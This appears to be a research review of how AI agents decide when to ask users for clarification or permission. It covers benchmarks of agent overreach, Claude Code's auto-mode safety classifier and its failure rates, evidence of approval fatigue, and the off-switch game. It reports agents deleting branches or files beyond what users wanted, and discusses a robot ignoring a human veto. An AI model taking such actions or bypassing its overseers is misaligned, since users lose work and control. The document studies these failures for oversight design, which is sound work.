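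Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume*, use one agent to spot gaps in the instructions and another to write the code. They removed information from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and let the agents ask for it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two agents solved 69.4% of the problems, significantly more than a single agent did. Separating the roles makes sense because a model that is writing code may fill a gap with a plausible assumption instead of asking.

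The decision to ask still depends on the model's own judgement, and *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods of this kind often miss necessary questions. Its method generates a wide range of possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, it had the best F1 score on the ClarifyCodeBench benchmark for all four coding agents tested. F1 rewards asking the necessary questions and penalises asking others. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains models to ask about the missing information that most affects software tasks.

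Ordinary success rates can hide how often agents guess. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tested agents that had to choose an item on a website, given a request and first-person images. It then examined the successful runs on 28 ambiguous tasks to check whether each agent had known which item the user meant. At least two items still fitted the request in 20 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 23 successes and 18 of Gemini's 21, so most of these successes were correct guesses.

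That may be acceptable. Terra failed only five of the 28 tasks, so even if every failure was a wrong guess, at least 80% of its guesses were right. A guess that good may be better than an interruption if the user can easily change the item, but probably not if the agent is about to buy it.

### When the answer arrives

An agent may build dozens of steps on an assumption before it notices that information is missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes 30 actions on a quarterly report before it finds out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

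They propose a simple limit on what a late answer can be worth:

value of the answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the actions so far that depended on it)

If 60% of the agent's actions so far depended on the choice of quarter, an answer about which quarter to use keeps at most 40% of its original value. Nearly all of the agent's actions depend on the goal of the task, so answers about the goal should lose value fast. Fewer actions depend on a particular input, such as which database to use, and the agent may be able to find that out by itself.

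To test this, the researchers removed information from 84 tasks and then supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of actions. The agents couldn't ask for the missing information. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, for two of the three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tasks are short, taking 6 to 20 actions with various tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tasks are repairs to real software.

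| Missing information | Nothing missing | Answer at 10% | Answer at 50% | Answer at 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The first row fits the theory very well. An early answer about the goal was almost as good as complete instructions, and most of the benefit was gone by halfway. In the software repairs, however, even an answer 90% of the way through improved the results for every kind of missing information, which contradicts the abstract's claim that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. An agent can often rewrite a faulty patch, so perhaps it loses less by starting in the wrong direction.

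The samples are small. The first row covers only 18 combinations of task and model, and some scores, such as the 1.00, are higher than the score with nothing missing, which must be partly chance. The third benchmark, a simulated company, provided little evidence about timing because the agents rarely succeeded there even with full instructions. We can reasonably conclude that agents should check the goal before they start, but how long other questions can wait seems to depend on the job.

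Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in the simulated company to see when models would ask questions if allowed to. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", an odd label given that every task had something missing, though some of the gaps were harmless. Its questions didn't help it much, and it succeeded in 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. All three models now have successors, so the rates may be out of date.

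### Several agents and one person

All of this assumes one agent and one user. But people now run several agents at once, and answering one agent's question can delay the answer to another's. Wang and colleagues model this situation with agents that each lack one fact. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question and continue either activity while it waits. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. If an agent finds the fact before the person answers, it withdraws its question.

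Each failed search makes the next one less promising, because the fact may not be in the records at all. Let p be the probability that it is there and α the probability that one search finds it if it is. After k failures, the probability that the next search succeeds is:

q(k) = p × α × (1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p × (1 − α)ᵏ]

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this gives 0.30 for the first search, 0.21 for the second and 0.14 for the third. In 100 such cases, on average, the fact is in the records in 60, and the first search finds it in 30. Of the 70 cases left, 30 still have the fact in the records. The second search finds it in 15 of those 70 cases, or 21%, and the third finds it in 7.5 of the remaining 55, or 14%.

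How long the agent should keep searching depends on the penalties for delaying, searching and asking. Suppose the agent has no other work, the person is available half the time, and the penalties are 1 for each period of delay, 0.1 for each search and 1 for each answer. The agent should ask at once if the penalty for submitting a question is no more than 1.5, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8. Once it has asked, it should keep searching whenever the person is unavailable, until five searches have failed.

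In the model, having other work to do can make an agent ask sooner. The agent loses little by waiting for an answer, whereas searching for it would take time away from the other work. An agent with nothing else to do may as well search first. In one example, adding one unit of other work raised the probability that the person would have to answer from 0.5 to 0.75. An agent that asks more questions is therefore not necessarily using its user's attention badly.

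When several agents have questions, someone must also choose which question the person answers first. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on how urgent the task is and how likely the agent is to find the answer alone always ranks the questions correctly. In their counterexample, the person is always available, an answer carries a penalty of 0.10 including the notification, and each agent can usefully search only once.

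| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 |

With only A and B to consider, the person should answer A first. In the first period, the person answers one question while the other agent searches, and the total cost is 5.11 in either order. If the person answers A first, there is a 0.9 chance that B still needs an answer, at a cost of 1.10, which adds 0.99 on average. If the person answers B first, there is a 0.25 chance that A still needs one, at a cost of 4.10, which adds 1.03.

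If we add task C, whose agent can't find the answer by searching, the first period costs 5.61 whether the person answers A or B first. If the person answers A first, B and C will probably both still be waiting, and the expected further cost is 0.9 × 2.20 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 2.04. If the person answers B first, A's search will probably succeed and leave only C, so the expected further cost is 0.25 × 5.20 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 1.75. B should now go first, although nothing about A or B has changed. A score based on each task alone would rank A and B in the same order with or without C.

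The best order is hard to calculate for many tasks, so Wang and colleagues use an approximation. They solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, and work out how much each pair loses by sharing one person. They tested the resulting policy on 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks:

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise approximation | 0.07% | 1.87% |
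| Plan for each agent separately | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% |

Most of the improvement comes from each agent choosing sensibly between searching and asking. For so few tasks, coordination between agents adds only about one percentage point on average. Coordination matters more as the number of tasks grows, and in simulations with 48 tasks it saved 12.1% compared with planning for each agent separately. The policy also needs reasonably accurate estimates. When it underestimated how often the person was available, it did slightly worse than separate planning.

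In a case study, agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol chose suppliers for a purchase, but their instructions left out the longest acceptable delivery time. A script simulated the person they could ask. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in three of four settings and tied in the fourth, where questions were quick and searches expensive. In the most favourable setting it saved 11.2% over separate planning, though the saving varied widely across only ten sets of tasks. The agents made no mistakes, so the study tested the coordination but not the effect of an agent misreading a document.

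A larger omission is that agents in the model never act on a guess. In practice, an agent can assume the most likely delivery time, much as the agents in *EgoUseBench* simply picked an item, and redo the work if the guess was wrong.

### Testing whether agents ask for permission

An agent that knows everything about a task can still exceed its authority. Pochampally wrote 156 short scenarios to test for this. Each has an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios independently, and the majority label served as the reference answer.

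The core of the test is 48 matched pairs of scenarios that are meant to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action is reversible, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the agent proposes moving a thumbnail image to the trash in one scenario and deleting it permanently in the other. A model that takes reversibility into account should be less willing to delete the image permanently.

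Ten models agreed with the students' majority on 51% to 73% of scenarios. To check what such a score means, Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule. The rule is to ask for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases about missing information, otherwise to ask for permission if it contains one of 14 risky words outside the instruction, and otherwise to act. This rule agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models' decisions changed in 22 to 34.

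He wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so it isn't a fair comparison, but it shows that a program can score well without using the features that should matter. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a real model, had a similar weakness. It had the highest agreement of all, yet raising the stakes never changed how often it chose to act.

But changing the decision within a pair isn't always right. When the user had asked only for a review of her calendar, every model was far less likely to edit it, and the same happened in the other pairs where nobody had requested the action. Most of the students still said to act in 8 of those 12 cases. The models may be too strict there, or the students too relaxed, and the benchmark results can't show which.

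The format of the question also affected the results. Pochampally gave the models the same 48 scenarios in five equivalent formats, with changes such as reordering the options or using more formal wording. The share of scenarios in which Claude Opus 4.8 chose to act shifted by at most 4.2 percentage points, but for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, it shifted by up to 52.5. A company that tested GPT-OSS-20B with only one format could therefore badly misjudge how cautious it is.

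The most worrying result came from giving the models simulated tools and letting them do the tasks. All ten asked for permission less often than they had when judging a proposed action in the same 48 scenarios:

| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

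The models judged a particular action with a list of options that included asking for permission, but they saw neither that action nor any mention of permission when they had to act. The mismatch therefore doesn't establish that they ignored their own judgement. An agent that moves the thumbnail to the trash, for example, has no need to ask about deleting it. Still, a designer can't use a model's answers about hypothetical actions to measure how often it will check with its users.

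The numbers also call for caution because the study is a preprint and its three students are a small group who don't represent most users. The students agreed only moderately, with a chance-corrected score of 0.54 on whether to act and 0.44 on which of the four responses to choose, where 1 is perfect agreement. The results for each of the four features come from 12 pairs in just three families of scenarios. In 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility, something else changed as well, such as whether the task could succeed.

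AuthorizationBench (2026) tests only what agents do. Pochampally describes it as having 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their authority. Across four models and three kinds of agent software, agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they had asked the user first. The benchmark is more realistic than DelegationBench because its tasks are based on real incidents. However, it counts only overreach, so it would not penalize an agent for constantly asking needless questions, whereas DelegationBench counts both errors. Neither benchmark measures how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations where the problem was likely to arise.

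Pochampally also gave three of the models written rules that determined the right decision. The models were right 97% to 100% of the time, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions. These were simple synthetic cases, but the models did much better on them than on the ambiguous scenarios. A user who writes "never delete anything permanently without asking me" is probably better protected than one who relies on the agent to work that out.

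## Claude Code and the limits of permission prompts

A rule like "never delete anything permanently without asking me" only protects a user who reads the question and refuses when she should. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits the files of a software project and runs commands on the user's computer. Its original settings made it ask before doing either. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on most of its plans, and Claude Code now rarely asks in new sessions.

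The company's main argument for the change was approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny when a person has to approve many actions.

### What experienced users did with the prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how people supervised Claude Code before the change. Users could already turn on full auto-approval, which lets the agent run every action without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

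Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and stopping. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

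This is plausible, but other explanations also fit. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user and may have preferred auto-approval from the start. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether people interrupted in time.

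The agent also stopped by itself. Anthropic took samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions and had Claude, its own model, identify the reasons. These were the most common:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
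| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | They changed the requirements | 5% |

By this count, the agent stopped much more often to ask what the user wanted than to ask for permission. But Claude, a model from the same family as the agent, classified the reasons for stopping, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying conversations to check its classifications. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is encouraging, though Anthropic accepts that the agent may still have stopped at the wrong moments.

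Claude also estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's API were irreversible. If the share in Claude Code is similar, most prompts are about actions the user could undo.

### Auto mode as a decision rule

In March 2026 Anthropic described a middle course between approving everything by hand and approving nothing. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users were accepting 93% of permission prompts. Auto mode replaces most of those prompts with a rule that depends on the type of action:

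| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files, or anything the user has allowed with a narrow rule | It runs |
| Editing files inside the project | It runs, because the user can review the edits through version control, which stores earlier versions |
| Anything else, such as running commands, fetching web pages or changing files elsewhere | A classifier allows or blocks it |

The classifier is a second language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. The classifier treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent prepared to delete branches from the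 remote server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, control returns to the person. If the agent is running with no person to ask, the software ends the process rather than treating silence as consent, as Electric Elves did.

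LookOut asked the user whenever its confidence fell in a middle range. In Claude Code's auto mode, when the classifier blocks an action, the agent first tries another route and asks the user only as a last resort. This works well if there is another route. When the blocked action is the only way to finish the job, the user still has to decide.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. In a test on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reconsiders only the blocked actions, using written reasoning, and it reduced that share to 0.4%. But it also let more dangerous actions through. The complete system missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be roughly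 9% to 30%.

Even a 0.4% error rate produces many mistaken blocks when dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the classifier would correctly block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 400 safe ones, so roughly five blocks in six would be mistakes. If users were asked about every block, they would soon learn to click "approve". In auto mode, the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a mistaken block, which is a good reason not to send every block to the user.

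In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without saying that it may overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

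Anthropic considered auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checked every action. Five months later, the company argued that few people check every action carefully.

### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research company recruited them and told them they were joining a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run it, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

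They refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A tester's review on top of the classifier would therefore have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% overall, so those commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

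Detection also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. It is unclear from the article whether the researchers placed the command at random. If they did, the fall is good evidence of fatigue, but if not, people who click quickly may have got through more prompts before they saw it.

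In records of ordinary use, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to let nearly any command through.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if that share were harmless. The contrast with plans also comes partly from the difference in the question, since people can reasonably dislike a safe plan. But the contrast does suggest that a user's attention is more useful on plans than on single actions, since a question about a plan changed what the agent did about 13 times as often.

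The experiment has several weaknesses. Anthropic designed it, and the company benefits if customers leave its agents running for longer. The testers weren't risking their own code, and someone who could lose a customer database may well read more carefully. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell how well they distinguished them from dangerous ones. The dangerous commands were also meant to be obvious, and the classifier may do worse on the ambiguous cases that caused trouble in March. For these reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate for a programmer working on her own project, but they probably don't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

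Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users did have something at stake, but they had chosen their own settings, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, serious harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode overall.

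In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking for approval. Willison also points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and asks for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

The new default took effect on 14 August for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, except where people had chosen a different setting. On 22 October the company said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps the following week. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

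### Do people always miss this much?

Two independent experiments found that people refused far more of the requests they should have refused:

| Experiment | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One in a session, often after dozens of harmless ones | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
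| Hossain and colleagues, prompt with consequences | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

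Both experiments made the reviewer's job much easier than it is in practice. The sessions were short, bad requests were common, and people had nothing to do except review. Earlier research on automation found that people monitor well under such conditions and badly when they have other work. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task and may have had no reason to expect trouble. Their result is probably closer to daily use, while the other two suggest what people can do when they pay attention.

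Not every approval in Yan's study was a mistake. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the study counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it. Excluding that call, people who were asked to approve each step refused 68% of the overreach.

Hossain and colleagues also tested what a prompt should contain. In their main example, a user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks to send a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but a reviewer who sees only the last step can't know that the agent built the file from the raw invoices several steps earlier.

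They compared four versions of the prompt, each with 20 participants:

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

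Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step, from showing the log to stating the consequence, reduced unsafe approvals by about eight points, but the sample was too small to rule out no effect. Once the prompts included the user's restriction, they took at least twice as long as the worst prompt. A programmer who sees a hundred prompts a day would spend nearly an hour on the last version, so the agent can reasonably ask that kind of question only occasionally.

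Letting users write rules in advance can also reduce the number of questions. Yan gave one group four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information) and asked them to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent those decisions back to them as prompts. They then approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Overall, the rules blocked only 97 of 245 overreaching actions, or 39.6%.

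It isn't clear why people with rules approved more. Setting a rule may have made them feel protected, or those who most disliked an action may have chosen "never" and so seen no prompt for it. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to this group, which weakens the comparison. Whatever the reason, an "ask me" rule protects people only if they answer the prompt well, whereas a "never" rule blocks the action without asking them.

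In Yan's third group, a model let some actions run and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven overreaching actions, but users blocked them only 53.9% of the time. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, as auto mode does, it would have stopped all seven, along with three actions that the task required.

Programmers' accounts are more flattering than the results of Anthropic's experiment. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Almost half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, while 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

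People said they adjusted their attention to the risk. About three-quarters checked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, while 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56.1% would never let it run commands with full administrator rights. These answers are useful for setting defaults because people can state such boundaries calmly in advance, but they are much less reliable evidence of how the same people respond to the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon. Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only mean that the user is tired.

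### When the review comes too late or not at all

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, including some security flaws that hadn't yet caused harm. User review was a factor in 105. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for a sensible decision. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was permanent.

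People post about disasters more than about near misses, so these percentages don't show how often agents do damage. But the reports raise a doubt about auto mode's second row, which lets the agent edit any file in the project. Most of the harm in these reports stayed inside the project, and some of the agents destroyed work that its owner hadn't yet saved to version control and so couldn't restore from it.

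Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them at the end of the session. It also shows the agent what each command actually did. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. The user makes one decision about a finished result, which is more like judging a plan than answering a hundred prompts. This doesn't protect secrets, because rejecting changes can't reverse an agent's reading of a password, so the filesystem still asks before the agent opens sensitive files.

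### What a veto is worth

A model from research on AI safety helps to calculate when asking is worthwhile. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Let U be the value of the action to the person, with 0 for switching off. If the person always decides correctly, the value of waiting for her decision is:

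E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the average result when the person stops every harmful action and allows every good one. The second is the best average result the robot can get alone, by always acting or always switching off. The difference can't be negative, for the same reason that free and accurate information can't make a decision worse.

Suppose an action is worth 10 with a probability of 0.8 and −20 with a probability of 0.2. Acting alone is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. With a perfect veto the result is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the veto is worth 4. If the person makes the wrong choice some of the time, she blocks some good actions and allows some harmful ones:

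| Chance that the person is wrong | Result with her veto | Value of the veto |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 33% | 4.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | −2.0 |

The robot does better by ignoring her if she errs more than one time in three. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a toddler alone on board, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes, however, that a robot too uncertain about what the person wants defers so often that it is of little help.

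The usual model of human error in the off-switch game doesn't fit approval fatigue. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, so they would almost never approve a very harmful action. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) similarly models a person who struggles to distinguish options of nearly equal value. But Anthropic's testers approved 86% of commands that were clearly dangerous. People who don't read a prompt are as likely to approve a disastrous action as a trivial one, and if their answer doesn't depend on the action at all, their veto has no value.

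In the game, the robot decides whether to respect the off switch. Giving a coding agent that choice would be bad, because it could use its user's inattention as a reason to stop asking. In Claude Code, Anthropic and the user make the choice, and the agent has to work within it.

The same calculation can put a price on a prompt. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, that approving it loses $1,000, and that the reviewer's time is worth $60 an hour. A perfect reviewer would save an average of $1 a prompt. The table uses the detection rates from Anthropic's experiment and assumes that the reviewer never refuses a harmless action:

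| Reviewer | Share of dangerous commands caught | Saving per prompt | Reviewing time worth the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | $1.00 | 60 seconds |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | $0.17 | 10 seconds |
| Average tester | 13.6% | $0.14 | 8 seconds |
| Tester after 50 prompts | 5% | $0.05 | 3 seconds |

If the average tester spends more than about eight seconds on a prompt, including the time to get back to work, the prompt costs more than it saves. Refusing harmless actions also costs money. If each harmless action is worth $2 and the reviewer wrongly refuses 3% of them, the loss is another 6 cents a prompt, which is more than the tired tester saves.

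These savings assume a fixed detection rate, but the rate also depends on the number of prompts. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who judges every request correctly up to a certain number and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 requests, the safest policy referred 64% of actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of dangerous actions. Referring everything let through 57%. The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan didn't measure on people, and two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous or needed approval. The mechanism is still believable, and Anthropic's testers showed a similar decline from a much lower starting point.

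The case against prompts also depends on the size of the loss. If a dangerous command would destroy $100,000 worth of data, even the average tester's review saves $13.60 a prompt, which easily justifies a minute of attention. With the classifier already in place, the tester would add only six catches in 1,053, so the review would save about 57 cents a prompt, enough to justify 34 seconds. If the loss were $1,000, review with the classifier in place would justify only about a third of a second.

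## Levels of autonomy for AI agents and how to set them

Developers usually choose a general level of autonomy that covers most of what an agent does, because hardly anyone will weigh the consequences of each command it might run. Several groups have proposed scales of autonomy since 2025, but they disagree about what a level should measure and whether one level can suit a whole agent.

### Five roles for the user

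Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy by how far its developers mean it to work without the user. They name each of their five levels after the role the user still has:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Controls the user must have | Example from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and makes suggestions | Does the planning; starts or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot |
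| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Can take over the agent's work or hand it back; shares a view of progress | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Can give detailed feedback, not only a yes or no | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves consequential actions; can set when the agent must ask | Devin |
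| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Has an emergency off switch | The AI Scientist |

They illustrate the levels with one agent, which has the same model and tools at every level. The user asks it to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy. As an operator, she does the research herself while the agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when she clicks a button. As a collaborator, she divides the work with the agent and can edit its part directly. As a consultant, she can pause the agent and request changes, but she may have no way to take over. As an approver, she sees the agent's plan but isn't asked to comment on it, and the agent contacts her when it needs a password. As an observer, she receives a finished report.

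The example supports their main claim, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A weak agent can run all day without supervision if it only does sums, while a developer may require a strong one to consult its user before every action. Capability still limits the sensible choices, because an agent that can't do the job alone is no use at level 5, but a developer doesn't have to choose the highest level the agent could manage.

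### Comparing the five roles with the ten levels

Feng and colleagues don't compare their roles with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation. A rough comparison looks like this:

| Role | Closest of the ten levels | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 2 to 5 | The user also plans the whole task |
| Collaborator | None | Each side does part of the work, and the parts can change hands |
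| Consultant | 4 or 5 for the plan, 7 for most of the work | The user supplies knowledge as well as approval |
| Approver | 5 for consequential actions, 7 or 8 for the rest | The level changes from action to action |
| Observer | 8 | The user can stop everything but can't refuse one action |

The older scale is more precise about what happens when a person doesn't respond. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes. The five roles don't include this distinction, so two "approver" agents could treat an unanswered request in opposite ways. The older scale also separates a computer that always reports what it did from one that reports only if asked.

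The five roles describe a long task better than the ten levels, which cover one decision at a time and don't specify who made the plan, whether the user can take over partway through, or whether the agent is asking for the user's permission or expertise. In the newer, five-role framework, the user can also be another AI agent.

Claude Code's original settings do not fit neatly on either scale. It asked before each edit and command, which is one of the controls at level 1, but it did the planning itself, as agents do at levels 3 and 4. The user's job is very different depending on whether "approval" means checking everything or only the few actions that the agent considers important.

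### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that gives the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would give a private copy of the agent to an outside body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the research nonprofit METR, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. That body would run its own tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. If the developer later added a tool that could alter a database, they would have to renew the certificate.

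A certificate would help people who combine agents from different companies. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of level 5 agents might hardly communicate and be difficult to steer.

The certificate would be less useful as a safety guarantee. It could show that an agent asks for approval, but not that anyone reads the request, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that can earn money on its own after a single click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click.

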